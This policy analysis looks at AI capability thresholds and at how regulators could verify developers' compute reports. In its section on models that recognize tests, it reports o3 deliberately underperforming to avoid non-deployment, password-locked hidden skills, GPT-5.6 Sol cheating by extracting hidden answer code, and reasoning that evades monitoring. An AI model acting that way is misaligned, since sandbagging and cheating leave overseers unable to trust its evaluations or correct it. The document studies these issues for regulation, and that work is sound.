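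Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler index, a weighted average of nine tests. AI models grade many of the answers. The firm released version 4.1 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.0.1 by November. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI graders, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same. A legislature could avoid such shifts by adopting one fixed version, but that version would become less useful over time, as a single benchmark does.

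### Measuring capability by the length of a task

A time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work, which is easier for a legislator to understand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has the model try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

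METR (2026) gives the formula behind the estimate:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to a model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. It estimates the error by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

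The error is very large. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 the range is 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI notes. The choice of method adds to the uncertainty, as METR's own alternatives show:

| Model | Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
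| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counted as success | more than 270 hours |

With a legal threshold of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would be covered under the standard method but exempt if the regulator used only private tasks. The change in the third row improves the model's record yet shortens its horizon, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner. Courts would likely be uncomfortable with a measure that let a developer escape a duty by making its model more reliable.

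A new set of tasks can also change old results. When METR expanded its collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). Even the expanded collection is now too easy, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR can build longer tasks, but a human expert will have to spend days on each one, or someone will have to guess how long an expert would take.

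### Why one model gets several scores

Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. The prompt matters, since a model may fail simply because it misunderstood what the tester wanted. Tools also matter, because a model that can run code can check its own work. The amount of computing the tester allows limits how long the model can reason and how many times it can try. On a test of analyzing software without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

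*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, measures the effect of elicitation unusually clearly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize tested the same model on the same games with two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The other also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

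| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that kept the reasoning | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, harness that kept the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
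| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Scores for one model with one set of parameters ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. The better harness also cost less at every level of effort. If a law fixed the budget for each test, most of this gap would therefore remain, because spending the same amount produces very different results in different harnesses.

Developers who want to sell a model usually look for the setup that gives the best score, and each of OpenAI's launch figures is the highest score at any effort level. A developer trying to avoid a legal duty would have reason to look for a weak setup instead. The law could require testers to try several harnesses, including the developer's own, and count the highest score. Even that score might understate the model's capability, since somebody could invent a better harness after release.

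### Models that recognize tests, and developers who tune to them

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave better or worse during a test than in real use.

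Some models have also underperformed on purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that o3 deliberately got some chemistry questions wrong after reading that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The researchers had set up the situation to tempt the model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary tests. But a legal capability threshold would create the same temptation in real tests, and future models will probably have read about the threshold.

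Testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability by briefly training the model on examples of the task. In 2024, researchers built models that concealed a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and training on a few examples usually restored the skill. Outside testers need the developer's permission to retrain a model. They may also learn less from reading its reasoning. In tests that asked models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

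Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest software work. But a legislator worried about cyberattacks might care more about whether a model can break into the test than whether it can pass it. A law would have to specify beforehand how to count cheating, because the model scores 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success.

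Developers can also raise a score without improving the model much. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on a popular leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked about 32nd. Time horizon estimates were once easy to inflate too. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the large conclusions people were drawing from just 14 samples. A developer could have raised the estimate substantially by training its model on similar tasks.

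Old test material may accidentally leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen these weaknesses during training, so it built a version of the test from weaknesses found between June and August 2026. The model scored 39% on that version. Earlier exposure may not explain the whole difference, because the new weaknesses may also be harder to exploit.

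A regulator can check for tuning by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but Epoch AI keeps others secret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Tuning would tend to produce the opposite result, but with only 48 problems the difference was not statistically significant. A legal test would need a larger secret set and a way to replace questions as they leaked.

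### How well training compute predicts capability

Training compute is much easier to measure consistently than capability. The European Commission expects compute estimates to be within 30% of the true figure, while the top of the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 11 times the bottom. It is harder to tell whether training compute is still a good guide to what a model can do.

It does if the developer keeps the same methods. Ho and colleagues studied three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way, and used the formula

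C = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. With their average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so that is worth about eight months of progress.

b also varies between developers and over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a model that matched one trained a year earlier with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵. But their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three generations of Llama give different values of k. On the central estimate, and with chips improving by 49% a year, the cost of a fixed capability would fall about ninefold a year, much faster than the threefold fall assumed earlier for the spread of a dangerous capability.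 The hundredth organisation could then afford the dangerous capability after 1.6 years instead of 3.2.

Epoch AI's August data show that compute and capability are now only loosely related. Six models from the second half of 2025 took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and their scores range from 140.6 to 146.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, nine months older, scores 147.1 with about 50 times as much. The ranges for these two models overlap and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but only an enormous error would restore the expected order. American state thresholds cover Grok 4 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also 3% short of the EU's threshold.

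Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. If each example had 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training took about 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion, or 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would be less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, far below the one-third at which the EU treats whoever modifies a model as a provider. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of progress because the usual relationship may not hold for them.

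Small models have become surprisingly strong overall. Willison (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. The difference in compute may be smaller than these parameter counts suggest, because large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and a small model may have trained on far more text.

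Training compute totals also leave out the reasoning a model does when it is used, such as the extra effort that more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard harness. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

### A presumption, a ranking or a bright line

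A capability score is good enough to support a legal presumption. A law could presume that every model scoring above 145 on a named version of an index needs oversight. Errors of a few points would mainly affect models near that threshold, and their developers could offer other evidence. The EU uses a compute threshold in this way, and a law could apply the presumption to any model that crossed either the compute or the score threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which falls just short of the EU's compute threshold, would then be covered because of its score. A developer seeking an exemption should have to show weak results in several harnesses, on fresh questions and after some extra training, because a single low score is easy to produce.

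The evidence also supports sorting models into broad groups, such as those within a year of the leader and those further behind. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges extend much further above the central score than below it, which suggests that much of the error is common to all models. If so, the difference between two models' scores is probably more reliable than either score. But an exact ranking would be a poor basis for a legal duty. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are only 0.3 points apart, and the order of close rivals changes with the subject. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%).

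No current capability score is reliable enough to serve as a bright line with heavy duties on one side and none on the other. Training compute works better as a bright line because the parties can usually agree on which side a model falls. But it becomes a weaker indicator of what a model can do each year, so it suits light duties, such as registering a model or submitting it for tests.

A bright line could also depend on something a model has done. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Experts found that the model, without its usual safeguards, could use previously unknown weaknesses to run code in well-defended browsers. Poor elicitation can't produce a false success like this, though testers still have to check that the model didn't cheat.

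Failing such a test proves much less. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It had no usable time horizon for the model, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but a developer could hardly present it in court as a measurement.

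## How a false report would be caught without evidence from the chip

Rules on data centers, cloud services, models and developers depend partly on companies' own reports, and regulators still have no independent technical way to check the compute figures in them.

A developer could misstate the size of a training run or leave it out of the report. An auditor can check a false figure against the records behind it, but an unreported run has no figure to check. To find such a run, investigators have to start from something it used, such as chips, money, electricity or employees' time.

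### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to staff of the evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal AI tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

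METR published a long assessment on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

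METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was not an audit of compute figures, but it shows what an evaluator can learn by comparing a company's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, the company called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but its readers couldn't have known how close the figure was to 2.

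Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove non-public information from them. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed material and whether the findings depended on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

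A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the basis for these redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Companies don't always redact so much. Earlier in the year, METR reviewed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A law could reduce the problem by entitling the regulator to a confidential, unredacted copy.

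### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
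| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a further test of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no payment; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the models' internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

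None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI has declared all its training runs. METR will probably have to accept OpenAI's word for which run is the largest.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a compute total left out a month of training and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not what. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such disclosure rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot.

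According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any additional access, but it can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is not a public authority. If Transluce found something wrong with a model that OpenAI used only internally, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

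Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's access may be too narrow for a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so either could end them if an evaluator's questions became inconvenient.

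### The December 31 deadline for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The promise comes from a September accord that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By December 31, they must also form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

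So the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although both own a great deal of AI compute and Microsoft trains large models.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to treating an auditor's signature as proof that a model is safe, but it applies much less to claims about compute. An accountant could test the claim "We trained this model on 2,400 H100s at this site for 60 days" against invoices, staff rosters and electricity bills.

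California's SB 53 divides the work in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the law, which Ziosi co-wrote, calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the claims. This is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws, since legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may mean acting too late. The report finds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating companies and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports could also expose a missing declaration, for instance if a hospital reported an attack by a model that its developer had never declared.

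Independent experts are scarce. For example, since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. Such moves are normal in a small field, but an auditor who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to be lenient with it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help a little.

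### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things an auditor would not think to ask about. The chance that one of them does depends largely on how many know the report is false. If 40 people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If only five know, it is about 10%. The real chances are unknown, and people influence one another's decisions, but large training runs have so far involved enough engineers, finance staff and technicians to make keeping such a secret risky. The risk of exposure may fall as AI systems do more of the work and fewer people need to know.

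SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks or violations of the Act, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed that the electricity bill was too high for the declared training would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably suspect a breach of the law. Legislators could extend SB 53's protections to contractors and data center staff, who are well placed to notice an undeclared cluster.

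A tip alone proves little, since employees can misunderstand what they see or hold a grudge. It mainly helps an investigator decide which records to request.

### Invoices and accounts

Records are more convincing when somebody other than the developer holds a copy. Chip sellers keep their own invoices and cloud providers keep their own billing logs, so a developer that falsifies its books also has to persuade or deceive those companies. The German payments company Wirecard shows what can happen when auditors don't check records with the outside company that holds them. It collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet turned out not to exist. For years, its auditors had accepted papers from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly.

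Purchase records work well for finding hardware, but they don't show what it was used for. If the trading firm that ignored the register owned 30,000 H100s, it would have paid about $900 million for them, and the seller's books would show the sale. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform at most about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The firm could have used that to train three models above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or seven models of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, below the threshold. To find out which, an investigator would need the firm's job logs or somebody who worked on the models. If the chips were photonic, the invoice would still give their number and price, but the investigator could only guess at the upper limit on computing.

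Financial accounts are less precise. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and often set the threshold at around 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 0.5% is $200 million, which is more than the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on rented H100s (about $174 million). An auditor could therefore approve the accounts without learning that the run took place. A regulator would need a separate audit of compute spending, with a much lower threshold.

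### Checking a training run against the electricity meter

The utility also keeps independent records of energy use, which Ansari notes regulators could convert into approximate FLOP. This check works best at a site used almost entirely for training models.

Take a developer that declares a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, on about 2,400 H100s over 60 days. At the usual 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours. That comes to about 1.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so the run should have used:

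(5 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1.03 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.9 million kilowatt-hours

The meter shows 6.1 million for the 60 days, and the site's records attribute 1.2 million to other work. The remaining 4.9 million fits the declaration. If the developer had performed three times as many operations as it declared, the run would have used 14.6 million and the meter would have shown 15.8 million, a discrepancy a regulator would notice.

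A smaller lie is easier to explain away. A developer that performed 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed could declare half as much and say it had achieved only 20%. If the chips draw the same power either way, energy use would be 9.7 million kilowatt-hours in both cases. This excuse would be plausible because Microsoft did get about 20%. So even with familiar GPUs, the energy check is accurate only to within about a factor of two unless the regulator also sees performance logs. The developer could also attribute the extra energy to serving customers. At a site that used 100 million kilowatt-hours for that, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would add less than 10%.

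Suppose the declaration and the 4.9 million kilowatt-hours stay the same, but the developer uses an unfamiliar chip that might be no more efficient than the H100 or ten times as efficient.

| Efficiency, FLOP per kilowatt-hour | Energy the declared run should have used | Computing that 4.9 million kilowatt-hours could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 × 10¹⁸ (same as the H100) | 4.9 million kilowatt-hours | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
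| 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 million kilowatt-hours | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.03 × 10¹⁹ (ten times the H100) | 0.49 million kilowatt-hours | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The meter reading is equally consistent with an honest developer and with one that performed ten times as many operations as it declared, which would be five times the EU's threshold. If an honest developer with very efficient chips declared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used the other 4.4 million kilowatt-hours to serve customers, it might struggle to prove that it hadn't trained a larger model.

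A regulator could narrow the range by having its engineers train a small model of known size on a few of the machines and measure the electricity at the wall. A job of 10²¹ FLOP should use about 970 kilowatt-hours if the chips are as efficient as the H100 and 97 if they are ten times more efficient. This would work even for analog chips if the regulator counted the operations a digital chip would have needed. But a dishonest developer might leave its chips badly tuned to make them look inefficient, so the regulator's engineers would have to tune them themselves or get help from the chip's manufacturer.

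### What an inspection adds

Inspectors can check whether the machines on the invoices are in the building and whether there are others. They can check serial numbers, trace network cables to look for undeclared halls and question technicians separately. If the site has its own gas turbines, they can compare the turbines' power output with the supplier's gas deliveries. An unannounced visit is more useful than a scheduled one because the operator has no time to move equipment or rehearse answers.

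Inspectors can't see what a data center computed last month, because its racks look the same whether they have been training one large model or serving millions of customers. Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Ansari points out that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, whatever chips are inside, but a more efficient chip gives off less heat for the same computing.

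### Whether these checks are enough at home

Supporters of human and documentary checks think the main thing missing is access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development, and that they should have the same level of access as employees. People with that access could notice an undeclared run because colleagues would talk about it and it would occupy machines that others wanted to use. According to the American Enterprise Institute, mandated transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments.

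Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the standards of independence that apply to accountants. Most importantly, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and can punish a bank that misleads them.

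METR's finding on the early warning threshold is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, but it applies to voluntary arrangements, and a legislature could remove it. Courts can already compel a company to produce documents, make its employees testify under oath, and order utilities, banks and chip sellers to hand over their copies. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand information from a developer and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary.

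With such powers, a regulator would probably catch a large company that hid a large training run on familiar hardware, because too many people and suppliers would have to keep quiet. The regulator would be much less likely to catch a small team that trained a capable model on a few thousand very efficient chips of its own. The team's electricity bill would not stand out, and nobody would have a reason to request its records.

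### Agreements between rival states

These checks are much weaker between rival states because the government under suspicion also controls the other sources of evidence. It can order the utility to alter meter readings, the bank to falsify statements and the chip factory to omit a delivery from its records. No foreign court can compel any of them to cooperate. The host government could also expel evaluators from the other side, and it would have good reason to treat anyone with employee-like access as a spy.

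Whistleblowers could still expose a false report, but they risk prison or worse, so their evidence may come very late. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments began to grasp its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

Inspection has a better record where the banned thing is large and hard to hide. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could similarly count accelerators as they entered a data center. But a trained model can leave through a network cable, and inspectors at the gate can't tell what the accelerators are computing.

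Without access, a rival would have to estimate computing from satellite images. If its estimate of a site's power could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the highest plausible figure would be about twice the lowest. Adding a tenfold uncertainty about the chips' efficiency would make the highest plausible figure for computing about 20 times the lowest. The range could be wider still if the state had developed its chips in secret. On-chip meters could narrow it. Ansari argues that treaty hardware needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply, but the meters are not yet ready.
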